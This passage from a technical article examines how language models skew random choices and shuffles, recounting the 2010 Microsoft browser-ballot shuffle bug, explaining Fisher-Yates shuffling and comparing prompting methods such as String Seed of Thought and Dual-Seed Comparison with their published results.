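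Python drew from the target distribution itself, so its distance from the target came entirely from chance. A model making independent draws from exactly the right distribution would have had the same chance error and matched Python on average. A close underlying distribution therefore can't explain why the models beat Python.

We can estimate the size of that error from an example in the paper, which has 12 outcomes and therefore 84 samples. Independent draws would miss the target by about 0.14 on average. A list that filled quotas would miss by about 0.014. In such a list, an outcome that made up 10 of the 60 observations would get 14 of the 84 places, one that made up five would get seven, and other counts would be rounded where necessary. An average error well below 0.14 over many prompts therefore suggests that the model is filling quotas rather than drawing at random.

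Pournemat and colleagues ran two tests of independence, one on neighbouring samples and one on the transitions between outcomes, and found correlations in every model's output. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini for one sample per prompt, it strongly favoured the common outcomes and rarely gave the rare ones. The accurate proportions depended on the model having its earlier samples in context.

Someone who needs 84 practice records in the right proportions may well prefer quotas, because they remove chance variation. But in a raffle or a clinical trial, quotas let a participant who has seen most of the list work out what is still due.

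### When the prompt's order changes the pick

Models also have to make choices about order in tasks that aren't described as random. Gu, De and colleagues asked several Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with four options and give the correct answer. The prompt didn't say where to put the correct answer, and the models strongly favoured C. A student who noticed could beat the one-in-four odds by always answering C. Zhao and colleagues found that six other models also distributed correct answers unevenly, even though the prompt asked for an even spread.

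The order of the options in a prompt can influence which one the model picks. Gu, De and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the model favoured "up". When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", it favoured "left" and "right". The third word was among the favourites both times, as one would expect if the model preferred a position rather than a word, but two orders aren't enough to prove this.

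Both the words and their order usually affect a model's choice. Yang and Zhang separated the two effects by running their 50/50 word choices, such as "sun" or "moon", in both orders. They marked one word in each of the 11 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the marked word 75.5% of the time when it came first and 62.6% when it came second. The model preferred the marked words in both positions, and listing them first added about 13 percentage points. Averaged over both orders, it chose the first-listed word about 56% of the time. Qwen 3 preferred the first word much more strongly.

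The direction of the effect isn't consistent, however. Van Koevering and Kleinberg varied whether their prompt named heads or tails first. People start with heads 87% of the time when heads is named first and 67% when tails is. GPT-3.5 shifted in the same direction, from 76% to 50%. Qwen did the reverse, starting 47% of its sequences with heads when the prompt named heads first and 91% when it named tails first.

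When the model shuffles the headphones, its order may therefore depend partly on the order in which it received them. A seller whose product always comes first in the database could gain or lose from that, depending on the model.

### Asking a model to shuffle

Direct tests of shuffling appear to be very rare. Van Koevering and Kleinberg mention them as a subject for future work. In the other studies of sequences and positions, models picked one item, placed one answer or wrote a series of repeated draws. None of these studies had a model reorder a whole list and counted how many of the possible orders appeared, or how often each item came first. So there is good reason to expect models' shuffles to be skewed, but there is no reliable figure for how skewed they are.

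Gemini's block of ten digits is the closest thing to a shuffle in the published outputs, since it contains every digit once. A fair shuffle of ten items would repeat the previous order about once in 3.6 million attempts, but Gemini repeated it dozens of times in a row. This is only indirect evidence about shuffling, because the prompt asked for independent digits.

A proper test of shuffling would take few requests for a short list. Four items have 24 possible orders. A fair shuffler would produce about 21 of them on average in 50 separate requests, and would produce all 24 about 86% of the time in 120 requests. A model that gave only five or six orders would be easy to spot. Subtler biases are harder to see, as in the example of four headphones, A, B, C and D.

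Suppose that a model ordering four items puts A first 40% of the time and each of the others first 20% of the time, then arranges the remaining three fairly. All 24 orders appear. The six that start with A each have a probability of 6.7%, and the other 18 each have 3.3%, so no single order is common enough to attract attention. The entropy is 4.51 bits, close to the 4.58 bits of a fair shuffle. In a sample of ten lists, A would typically come first in four, but a fair shuffle puts A first at least four times in 22% of such samples.

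Over 1,000 shoppers, though, A would come first about 400 times instead of 250. Counting first places reveals this fairly quickly. If 100 lists split 40, 20, 20 and 20, the chi-square statistic is

(40 − 25)²/25 + 3 × (20 − 25)²/25 = 9 + 3 = 12

and a fair shuffle would give a result that large less than 1% of the time. Counting all 24 orders is less sensitive to this particular bias, because it spreads the same excess over many small counts. With 100 lists, it would detect the bias only about half the time.

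A shuffle can be unfair even if every item comes first equally often. Suppose a prompt lists four products in the order A, B, C, D. The model chooses fairly which product goes first, then copies the other three in the prompt's order. The possible results are ABCD, BACD, CABD and DABC. Each product comes first a quarter of the time, but D comes last in three of the four lists, and A is never lower than second.

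Checking how often each product appears in each position isn't enough either. If the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB each occur with probability 1/4, every product appears equally often in every position. Each product also comes before each other product half the time, and is equally likely to directly follow any of the others. But 20 of the 24 possible orders never occur, and the first product determines the rest of the list.

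| How the list is made | Orders that occur | A first | D last | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair shuffle | 24 | 25% | 25% | 4.58 |
| A favoured for first place | 24 | 40% | 27% | 4.51 |
| Fair first pick, the rest copied | 4 | 25% | 75% | 2 |
| Four balanced orders | 4 | 25% | 25% | 2 |

Models have made a similar mistake with pairs of numbers. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Kimi-K2 and Gemma 3 for 1,000 pairs in which a high first number should tend to go with a high second number. When the models generated the pairs in batches, the second numbers from all three passed the test when considered alone. They failed when the test included only pairs with a positive first number, because the models hadn't reproduced the relationship between the two numbers.

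With four products, a tester can count how often each complete order occurs, as well as how often each product comes first. Ten products have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to count this way, so the tester has to choose in advance which patterns to look for and may miss others.

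## The case for letting external code make the draw

The simplest response to skewed draws is to have external code make the draw. Programming languages can shuffle a list in a line or two of code, and the model can do the parts of the task that need language. Zhao and colleagues conclude from their test of 11 models that applications requiring statistical guarantees need external tools. They add that most practitioners already work this way, usually by having the model write Python code that calls a numerical library.

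Gu, De and colleagues propose giving the model a sampler that keeps its state between calls. The state is the internal value from which a pseudorandom number generator computes its next number. If software restarts the generator from the same seed for every request, every request gets the same "random" number. Gu, De and colleagues suspect this happened when Gemini models ran their own sampling code, because the draws stopped varying. A sampler that keeps its state would continue the sequence from one request to the next. The researchers didn't test this hypothesis with a model, but ordinary software has worked this way for decades. A web server can keep one generator running or get fresh random bytes from the operating system each time.

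### What the guarantee consists of

A developer who shuffles with code can calculate in advance how the results will be distributed. If code shuffles four pairs of headphones for each of 1,000 shoppers, any given pair will come first 250 times on average, and between 223 and 277 times in about 95% of such runs. The calculation assumes only that the generator's numbers are close enough to uniform and independent.

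The only way to find out how often a model picks each option is to count its answers, and the count applies only to the prompt that produced them. A developer would therefore need a new count for every language, rewording and new model version. A shuffling function receives only a list, so the wording of the prompt can't affect it.

Telling a model to choose evenly is no substitute for having code make the draw. When Zhao and colleagues told models to spread the correct answers to quiz questions evenly over A, B, C and D, GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of them at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. If the model instead wrote one correct and three wrong answers and code shuffled them, each letter would be correct a quarter of the time on average.

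Letting external code make the draw adds almost no time. Shuffling four items takes three random integers, which a computer produces in far less time than a model needs to write one word.

### Shuffling four options

Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates published a fair method in 1938, for use with pencil, paper and a printed table of random numbers. The modern version of the *Fisher-Yates shuffle* works through the list from the end. Starting from the order A, B, C, D:

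1. Pick a position from 1 to 4 at random and swap the product there with the one in position 4. If the pick is 2, B and D trade places, giving A, D, C, B.
2. Pick a position from 1 to 3 and swap the product there with the one in position 3. If the pick is 1, the list becomes C, D, A, B.
3. Pick position 1 or 2 and swap the product there with the one in position 2. If the pick is 2, nothing moves, and the final order is C, D, A, B.

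There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible series of picks, each with a probability of 1/24. Each series gives a different order, because the product picked first ends up last, the product picked second ends up just before it, and so on. There are also 24 possible orders, so every order is equally likely.

The range for each pick has to include the position the code is filling, so that a product can stay where it is. If a programmer leaves that position out, by picking from 1 to 3 in the first step and from 1 to 2 in the second, only six of the 24 orders can occur. No product keeps its original place, so the first product in the shop's database never appears first on the shopper's screen.

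A subtler mistake is to go through the list in turn and swap each item with one at a random position anywhere in the list. This *naive shuffle* is biased, though it looks more thorough than Fisher-Yates. With three items there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely series of picks but only six orders, and 27 isn't divisible by six, so the orders can't all be equally likely. ABC, CAB and CBA each result from four series (14.8%), and ACB, BAC and BCA each result from five (18.5%). A better random-number generator wouldn't help, because the bias occurs even when every pick is perfectly random.

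With four products, the naive shuffle has 256 series for 24 orders, which doesn't divide evenly either. Tracing each product through the swaps gives these chances of coming first:

| Original position | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 29.3% |
| 3 | 24.6% |
| 4 | 21.1% |

For every 1,000 shoppers, the product in position 2 would come first about 293 times and the product in position 4 about 211 times. A developer who looked at a dozen shuffled lists wouldn't notice the difference, which is a good reason to use the programming language's built-in shuffle where it has one.

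A generator with a 32-bit seed can't shuffle a long list into every possible order. It can produce about 4.3 billion different sequences, but 13 items have about 6.2 billion orders. This doesn't matter for four pairs of headphones, and a generator with a larger seed avoids the problem for longer lists.

### Where to put the shuffle

A developer building a shopping assistant can shuffle at several points, and the choice affects which biases the shuffle removes.

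The application can shuffle the list before it enters the prompt. This needs no change to the model's instructions, and it is the only one of these designs that necessarily varies what the model reads. But the model still writes the answer and may reorder the products, for example by putting the one it ranks highest first, so that the shopper's list is no longer in random order. Two shoppers who ask the same question may also get different recommendations, and the developer has to record the shuffled order to reproduce either answer.

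Alternatively, the model can return a structured list, with each product's name, price and assessment in separate fields, and code can shuffle the entries before displaying them. The shopper then sees a uniformly random order, whatever order the model wrote them in. But each assessment has to make sense on its own, because after the shuffle "cheaper than the previous pair" may follow the wrong product, and "option C" may refer to a different one. The application also can't show the answer word by word as the model writes it, since the entry that belongs at the top may be the last one written.

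A developer who wants flowing prose can have code draw the order first, then instruct the model to discuss the products in that order and compare each one with the last. A program has to check that the model followed the order, which is easy if each product has its own heading and harder in continuous paragraphs.

| Design | Random order for the model | Random order for the shopper | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
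| Shuffle before the prompt | Yes | Only if the model keeps the order | Recommendations may vary between shoppers |
| Shuffle the structured answer | No | Yes | Each entry must stand alone |
| Fix the order, then write to fit | Only if the prompt lists products in that order | Yes, once code has checked it | Checking, and a new attempt if the model strays |

All of this is straightforward when the shop already has the list. If the model has to find the options, by searching the web or from memory, code can shuffle them only afterwards. Shuffling the structured answer still works with a single request. The other designs need two requests, one for the model to find the products and another for it to compare them after code has shuffled them. The second request costs money and takes time, but it stops the order in which the model found the products from influencing the comparison. Shuffling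 can't make up for the model failing to find a good product.

A system can also combine the designs. Code can shuffle the products before the model reads them, then shuffle the finished assessments before the shopper sees them. The two shuffles should be independent, so that a product the model reads first isn't more likely to appear first on the screen.

### Random order, rotation and counterbalancing

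A random order gives each product the same chance of coming first, but the number of times each one does can still be uneven. If 20 people test an assistant with four products, an even split would put each product first five times. With random orders, a given product will come first between two and eight times in about 93% of such tests. Rotating the list by one place for each new person puts each product first exactly five times.

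Rotation equalises positions but keeps most products next to the same neighbours. *Full counterbalancing* uses every possible order equally often, so it equalises everything about the order, including positions, neighbours and which of two products comes first. For four products this takes 24 people, or a multiple of 24. For ten products it would take more than 3.6 million, so researchers use a smaller set of orders that balances positions and neighbours.

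Exact balance requires a shared record of which order comes next. In *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, an analysis of a faulty shuffle, software architect Rob Weir (2010) points out that a central server can rotate through a list, whereas programs that set the order separately on each user's computer need some source of randomness. However, a rotation is easy to predict. A compromise is to shuffle the 24 orders, use each one once, then reshuffle. This gives exact balance after every 24 people, although anyone who has seen the first 23 orders in a round can work out the last.

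The extra work of rotation and counterbalancing makes very little difference for a busy assistant. With random ordering, a product's share of first places will usually be within 2.7 percentage points of 25% for 1,000 shoppers, and within about 0.3 points for 100,000. Rotation and counterbalancing matter most in small studies, where a few extra first places could change the result.

### What shuffling does for the model's own reading

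Shuffling the list before it enters the prompt also stops the model's position bias from favouring the same product every time, because each product is equally likely to land in the favoured position.

But the bias still affects each individual answer. To reduce that effect, the application has to query the model with several orders and combine the results.

In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four-option multiple-choice questions to six models that accept sound as well as text, moving the correct answer to each position in turn. Accuracy shifted by around 5 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Qwen models, and by up to nearly 24 for Phi-4-Multimodal. Voxtral-Mini-3B tended to avoid option D in written questions and to prefer it in spoken ones.

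They then asked each question in several orders, either the four rotations or all 24 orders, and took the majority answer. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and test set. The average gain, calculated from their published scores, was 2.7 percentage points with four rotations and 4.2 with all 24 orders, so rotation gave about two-thirds of the benefit with a sixth of the requests.

The effect on the bias itself was less consistent. Lin and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied between questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, relative to average accuracy. Using all 24 orders of the options reduced this variation in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and test set. The variation rose on three of the four test sets for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy was already fairly even across the four letters. The questions all had a known correct answer, so the size of the gain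 may not carry over to an assistant comparing products.

Ranking a list takes a different way of combining answers, because two rankings can agree on the order of most items and still not match. In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) shuffled the list in the prompt 20 times, got a ranking each time, and looked for the ranking that had the fewest disagreements with those 20 over the order of pairs. Suppose three shuffled prompts return the rankings ABCD, BACD and ABDC. Two of the three put A before B, two put C before D, and all three agree on every other pair, so the combined ranking is ABCD.

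Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 sort ten arithmetic expressions by value. Shuffling the expressions between runs and merging the resulting rankings raised its score from 83.5 to 89.6, where 100 is the correct order and −100 is the reverse. Merging five rankings gave on average 67% of the improvement from merging 20. Varying the temperature didn't help, which suggests that the benefit came from changing the order and not from sampling more varied answers. The models they tested are several generations old, and the stronger ones gained less, so a current model may improve less.

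### Choices the code can't see

External code can only make a draw that somebody has identified as a draw. In an open conversation, if a user mentions three restaurants in the middle of a paragraph and asks the assistant to pick one, no program outside the model has that list. Other choices go unnoticed, such as the name of a character in a story or the position of the correct answer in a four-option quiz that nobody asked the model to balance.

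Supporters can reply that many applications make the same kind of choice thousands of times, and that the developer knows what that choice is. For Zhao and colleagues' image descriptions, for example, code could draw each person's gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour from the required proportions, and the model could then write a description that fits. About 200 of 1,000 people would be Hispanic, as the targets required, whereas GPT-4o produced none. The model would still have to follow the details it received, but a program can check a stated coat colour much more easily than it can correct a skewed collection afterwards.

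When a user asks a model to pick a restaurant at random, the model has to recognise the request and pass the options to a tool, so the result still depends partly on the model. The case for external code is therefore strongest where the developer knows in advance what choice has to be made.

### Equal places, unequal descriptions

A random order doesn't make the descriptions fair. A model might write five enthusiastic lines about one pair of headphones and two dull lines about another, and shoppers may prefer the pair with the better description wherever it appears in the list. Code can limit the length of each description and require the same fields for every product, but it can't easily judge the tone.

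The developer can ask the model to assess each product in a separate request with identical instructions. This keeps any one product from becoming the standard for judging the others, but four products take four requests, and the model can't compare them directly. It also doesn't remove any preference the model has for a particular brand.

A random order makes the problem easier to measure. If a product always came first and shoppers often chose it, the developer couldn't tell whether its position or its description was responsible. With shuffled lists, position can't explain a lasting difference between products, so the difference must come from the products themselves or from what the model wrote about them.

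### The browser ballot

External code can also be wrong, as Microsoft showed publicly in 2010. The European Commission had been investigating how Microsoft bundled its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. To settle the case, the company agreed to show European users a screen offering rival browsers. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, competition commissioner Neelie Kroes expected more than 100 million people to benefit.

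Microsoft first planned to list the browsers alphabetically by maker, but several rivals objected that this would put Apple's Safari first. Under the final agreement, quoted by IT World Canada, the five leading browsers would appear "in random order each time the Choice Screen is presented". Users had to scroll to see another seven, and shuffling within each group couldn't remove that disadvantage.

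The Slovak technology site DSL.sk noticed that the order didn't look random. Weir, who worked for IBM and had long criticised Microsoft, copied the code from the screen and ran it 10,000 times in each of two browsers. A fair shuffle would put each browser in each position about 20% of the time.

| | First, run in Internet Explorer | Last, run in Internet Explorer | First, run in Firefox | Last, run in Firefox |
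|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 13% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Firefox | 21% | 12% | 25% | 6% |
| Opera | 21% | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| Chrome | 26% | 6% | 9% | 23% |
| Safari | 19% | 6% | 25% | 53% |

The screen appeared on computers where Internet Explorer was the default, so only the first two columns are relevant. Microsoft's own browser came last half the time, and Chrome took one of the first three places in 88% of runs. Weir saw no sign that the bias was intentional and called it a beginner's mistake.

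Microsoft's programmers made a different mistake from the naive shuffle. They used a sorting routine, which puts a list in order by repeatedly comparing two items, and made each comparison come out at random. Sorting routines rely on consistent comparisons. If A goes before B and B before C, the routine may put A before C without comparing them. With random comparisons, the result depends on which pairs the routine compares, and Internet Explorer and Firefox used different routines.

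A different sorting routine wouldn't have solved the problem. If every comparison is a fair coin flip and there are at most m of them, the probability of any order is a whole number divided by 2ᵐ. Five browsers have 120 orders, and no such fraction equals 1/120. A safe way to shuffle by sorting is to give each browser one random number and sort by those numbers, because the comparisons are then consistent with one another. (Two equal numbers would cause a small bias, so the code should avoid duplicates.)

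Microsoft first responded that the screen used "a code that randomly generates the results", IT World Canada reported. The code did use random numbers, but its results were far from uniform. Microsoft changed the code within about a week of Weir's analysis, according to The Register's *Microsoft rejiggers EU browser ballot after complaints* (2010), and ITPro's *Microsoft tweaks browser ballot* quotes the company confirming the change.

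Weir had recommended Fisher-Yates and tested it in the same way. Over 10,000 runs, the number of times each browser landed in each position ranged from 1,906 to 2,092. The chi-square statistic was 21.8, compared with 13,340 for Microsoft's version when run in the same browser. A fair shuffle would give 21.8 or more about 15% of the time.

So a developer can't assume that a draw is fair just because code made it. Weir was more surprised that nobody at Microsoft had caught the error than that a programmer had made it. Loading the page 20 times would probably have revealed the error, since a fair shuffle would put Internet Explorer last ten or more times in only about 0.3% of 20-load tests.

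But the error was also far easier to find and fix than a skew in a model. An outsider could read the function, run it 10,000 times in about five seconds and identify the faulty comparison. Replacing it corrected the order for every user, in every display language. A developer who finds that a model favours the first product has no such line to replace, and would have to pay for thousands of requests to learn whether a new prompt had helped.

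## The case for prompting models to produce their own randomness

Some assistants have nowhere to run external code, and a person using a plain chat window can change only the wording of a request. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point to agents that have to break ties through a text-only interface, and to sandboxed settings, such as educational software, where running tools could compromise security. They accept that a Python sampler gives unbiased draws efficiently wherever one is available, but they are concerned about systems without one, whose users may trust a model's draws because the model reasons correctly about the odds.

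A single answer may also need many small random decisions that nobody could list beforehand, such as the names, places and events in a story. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write a random string first and base its choices on it. For creative requests, the model tended to draft a template and return to the string to fill each gap. Across 100 requests with many good answers, the string raised the average number of distinct answers in eight attempts from 4.7 to 6.2, which was also more than when software supplied the randomness. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 instead gave 5.6, but it scored slightly better than the string on a combined measure of variety and quality (6.03 against 5.92).

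Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* that a model that must call a random number generator for a basic draw has "merely memorized the vocabulary of probability" and lacks competence in probability itself. This argument would apply even if every assistant had tools. They compare sampling to arithmetic, which researchers study in models even though calculators exist.

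That argument supports research more than it supports building a product this way. Reasoning can help a model get a sum right, but it can't make a number unpredictable. People are also bad at choosing randomly, picking 7 too often for example, and we don't conclude that they don't understand probability. Understanding probability arguably includes knowing when to use an external source of randomness, such as a coin.

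Prompting methods also get their randomness from the sampler. The sampler makes many more random choices when it generates a long text than when it answers a coin flip with one word, and the methods below try to collect the randomness from all of them.

### Fair flips from an unfair coin

In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann described how to get fair flips from a biased coin without knowing its bias. You flip the coin twice and count heads then tails as heads, and tails then heads as tails. If both flips match, you ignore them and start again.

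Two flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p are equally likely to come up heads-tails or tails-heads, each with probability p(1 − p), so the recorded flips are exactly fair whatever p is.

The method wastes flips because it discards every pair in which both flips match. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives two heads in 81% of pairs and two tails in 1%, which leaves 18% of pairs usable. Getting one fair bit takes an average of 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 pairs, or about 11 flips. The coin has 0.47 bits of entropy per flip, so even a perfectly efficient method would need about 2.1 flips per fair bit.

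Putting four pairs of headphones in random order would take many more flips. Five fair bits give a number from 0 to 31. The procedure can match the numbers 0 to 23 to the 24 possible orders and draw five new bits if the number is higher. That takes 6.7 fair bits on average, or about 74 flips of the 90% coin.

The trick requires independent flips and a constant bias. Suppose the first flip of each pair lands heads 90% of the time and the second 50%. Heads-tails then has probability 0.45 and tails-heads 0.05, so the corrected coin still lands heads 90% of the time. Many models also alternate faces when they write a series of flips in one response. If the flips strictly alternate starting with heads, every pair is heads-tails and the result is always heads.

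Separate stateless calls with the same prompt and settings meet both conditions much better. But a program has to make the 74 calls and keep count of the pairs, and that program could have shuffled the headphones itself. If the model always gives the same face, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in one language, the procedure never finishes.

### One string as a seed

Misaki and Akiba's *String Seed of Thought* fits the whole process into one response. Their prompt tells the model to write a complex random string, base every random decision on it, and use all of its characters. It doesn't specify the arithmetic. When all options were meant to be equally likely, models most often added up the numerical codes computers use for the characters, divided by the number of options and kept the remainder.

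A model might generate the short string "k7Qz", whose character codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. To pick one of four products, the model divides 365 by 4, gets a remainder of 1 and, counting from zero, picks the second product. To put all four in order, it can divide by 24, the number of possible orders. The remainder is 5, so it picks the sixth order alphabetically, which is A, D, C, B. DeepSeek-R1's strings were longer, averaging about 45 characters.

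Adding characters reduces the effect of the bias in each one. Suppose a model simulates a coin flip by adding the characters' codes and taking the remainder after dividing by 2. If each code independently has a 70% chance of being even, the remainder is 0 in 70% of cases with one character, 58% with two, 51.3% with four, and 50.03% with eight.

One of Misaki and Akiba's two theorems generalises this example. It assumes that the characters are independent of one another. For each character, let d be the total variation distance between its remainder and an even spread over M options. In the theorem's simplest form, where M is a prime number, the distance of the final draw from an even spread is at most

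½ × √(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ)

plus an allowance for chance variation in a finite number of draws. In the coin example, M is 2 and every d is 0.2, so each extra character multiplies the error by 0.4. The bound shrinks with length as long as d is below 0.5 for most characters.

The other theorem allows each character to depend on the ones before it, as characters in model-written text do. It assumes instead that every character in the alphabet keeps some minimum probability, whatever the model has already written. It also replaces the sum with a *hash function*, a formula that scatters strings across the options, and assumes that someone picked this formula uniformly at random from a suitable family. Misaki and Akiba suggest that the model can pick the formula, but its pick is likely to be skewed like its other choices. The same formula can be used for every call, so a developer could choose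 it with dice and write it into the prompt.

The minimum-probability assumption is also fragile. Top-p sampling gives unlikely tokens a probability of zero, and if that rules out even one character, this theorem's bound no longer improves with string length, although the string may still contain plenty of entropy. In 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, Misaki and Akiba found that the minimum held only approximately, while the remainders of neighbouring characters were close to independent. Both theorems also assume that the model does the arithmetic correctly.

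The test used 100 separate calls for each model and task, and was repeated ten times. The score is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises the more they differ. The table gives average scores in thousandths, first for an ordinary prompt and then with the string. The nine-option task gave one option a 36% chance and the others 8% each.

| Model | Fair coin | 30/70 coin | Three equal options | 10/20/70 | Nine options |
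|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 111.5 → 3.5 | 136.0 → 15.3 | 117.3 → 15.7 | 297.3 → 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 → 4.4 | 117.3 → 9.6 | 60.6 → 7.1 | 113.1 → 9.8 | 290.3 → 34.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 3.3 → 0.9 | 86.1 → 13.1 | 67.1 → 10.3 | 115.5 → 17.4 | 61.6 → 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4 → 3.4 | 109.5 → 2.5 | 104.6 → 1.8 | 108.7 → 1.3 | 260.6 → 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1 → 3.0 | 69.6 → 1.5 | 106.3 → 5.0 | 49.5 → 4.3 | 138.2 → 18.1 |
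| Random-number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 13.7 |

A model that always gives the 70% option scores 117.3 on each of the two tasks that include one. Several of the ordinary prompts scored close to that, showing the same habit of returning the likeliest answer that Yang and Zhang found. Using the string largely eliminates this habit. For DeepSeek-R1 on nine options, the total variation distance fell from 0.46 to 0.14, compared with 0.13 for a random-number generator making the same number of draws. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also improved, but they still did much worse than the generator on that task.

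QwQ-32B did worse on the fair coin with the string than without it, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Misaki and Akiba did find a weakness when they examined 1,000 of its strings, 947 of which began with the digit 7. In 50 responses, the model ignored the rest of the string and chose heads or tails from the first character's code. Forty-five of those 50 strings began with 7, and these produced 43 tails and two heads. Most of the other responses used more of the string, so the shared first character did little harm.

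Small models sometimes did much worse with the string. Qwen3-1.7B's score on the fair coin worsened from 20.8 to 106.7, and Qwen3-4B's from 1.4 to 7.5. Misaki and Akiba attribute such failures to limited reasoning ability, since the model has to devise a procedure and carry it out.

Longer strings don't always help. When Misaki and Akiba told DeepSeek-R1 how many characters to write for the nine-option task, the total variation distance fell from 0.45 with eight characters to 0.14 with 24, then rose to 0.26 with 128. They suggest that arithmetic errors become more likely as the sum gets longer. A string of about 24 characters would be a sensible starting point for an assistant without tools choosing among 24 orders, although Misaki and Akiba didn't test the method on shuffling a list.

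### Two strings compared

Guo and colleagues object that a method built on one string inherits that string's biases. Their *Dual-Seed Comparison* has the model write two strings of 16 characters and rearrange each one at random. At each position, the model then writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. The 16 results form a binary number from 0 to 65,535, and dividing it by 65,536 gives a value between 0 and 1.

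Suppose the two characters at some position are independent draws from the same distribution, however skewed. Swapping them changes nothing about their probabilities, so the first is higher exactly as often as the second. The remaining possibility is a tie. If pₐ is the probability of character a, two independent draws match with probability

γ = Σ pₐ²

The two unequal cases split the rest evenly, and ties count as 0, so

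P(1) = (1 − γ)/2

With 95 equally likely characters, γ is 1/95 and P(1) is 0.495. The models' strings had a γ of about 0.02, which gives a P(1) of 0.49. An uneven choice of characters therefore moves P(1) little from 0.5 unless one character dominates. If the same character filled a position 95% of the time, as the digit 7 did at the start of QwQ-32B's strings, P(1) for that position would be about 0.05.

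This is von Neumann's idea applied to characters, except that he discards ties. Guo and colleagues keep them because, they say, breaking ties at random would need an outside source of randomness. Skipping tied positions and comparing more characters would also remove the tie bias, without outside randomness.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on five continuous distributions, including the uniform distribution and the bell curve. They made 200 separate calls for each pairing of model and distribution, and repeated this five times. The next table uses the published scores to average the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap over the five distributions. With 200 draws, a gap above 0.096 fails the test at the 5% level, and a perfect sampler would average about 0.06.

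| Model | Ordinary prompt | One string | Two strings | Distributions under 0.096 with two strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 4 of 5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 3 of 5 |

Two strings gave the smallest gap in 24 of the 25 combinations. The exception was MiniMax-M2.5 on the exponential distribution, where the gap was 0.084 with one string and 0.097 with two. The improvement was large, but the average gap was still too big to pass in 13 of the 25 combinations.

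The comparison also puts the one-string method at a disadvantage. Guo and colleagues limited both methods to 16-character strings, although Misaki and Akiba had found that DeepSeek-R1 did clearly worse with 16 characters than with 24. The two-string prompt gives every step of the arithmetic, while the one-string prompt leaves the model to invent a procedure. Guo and colleagues didn't test one string with equally explicit instructions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the second string.

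The models often got the arithmetic wrong. MiniMax-M2.5 got all 16 comparison results right in 6% to 24% of its answers, depending on the distribution. These errors barely changed the overall spread in most cases, because wrong values can be as varied as right ones. Converting the value into a less familiar distribution sometimes did more harm. For one skewed distribution, the conversion increased Claude Opus 4.6's gap from 0.12 to 0.22, but Qwen3.5-9B's errors happened to cancel some of its earlier bias.

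A shorter version of the method worked well for choices among a few options. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to write multiple-choice questions and spread the correct answers evenly across four positions. With an ordinary prompt, the model put 64% of the correct answers at C and 3% at A. With one string, it put 38% at C and 15% at A, and with two strings, each position received between 24% and 26%.

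The results for descriptions of people in coats were less consistent. Using two strings brought the share of men to 52%, close to the target of 49.5%, but 30% of the people were Hispanic instead of 20%, and 5% of the coats were brown instead of 14%.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed flip

Xiao and colleagues adapted *rejection sampling*, a standard statistical method that draws samples from an easy distribution and discards some so that the rest match a harder one. A program sends the model a proposed 0 or 1, each with a 50% chance, and a description of the coin it should imitate. The model answers T to accept or F to reject. After a rejection, the program sends a new proposal.

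For a coin that should give 1 with probability 75%, the model should accept every proposed 1 and a third of the proposed 0s. Out of 600 proposals, about 300 are 1s, and the model keeps them all. It also keeps 100 of the 0s, so 1s make up 300 of the 400 accepted results.

*Verbalized Rejection Sampling*, the method from Xiao and colleagues, uses outside randomness in the form they tested, because ordinary code supplies the proposals. They say that a fixed schedule of half 0s and half 1s would also work, but something outside the model would still have to supply it.

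For even draws, the model contributes no randomness. If the target is a fair coin, the model should accept every proposal, so the result is the code's flip. (If the proposals followed a fixed schedule, the result would too.) The same applies to an even choice among several products. The method is only interesting for uneven draws, where the model has to reject some proposals at random.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1 and collected 100 accepted results for each. Averaged over four wordings of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B missed the target by 0.20 when it answered directly and by 0.06 with the new method. Chance alone would make a perfect sampler miss by about 0.03. The other three models also improved, and in most cases their error fell by more than half.

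Accepting a third of the proposed 0s is itself a random choice, but this method helps partly because errors in that choice have a smaller effect on the final result. If the model accepts half of the proposed 0s instead of a third, an error of 17 percentage points, the share of 1s falls from 75% to 67%, an error of 8 points. However, if it rejects every 0, all the accepted results are 1s, as they would be if the model always gave the more likely answer.

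In one published response, Llama calculates the acceptance probability of one third, writes that it has no random-number generator, and rejects the proposal because a third is less than a half. If the model always did this, the method would fail completely for the 75% coin. The measured results are much better than that, so the model evidently doesn't do this every time.

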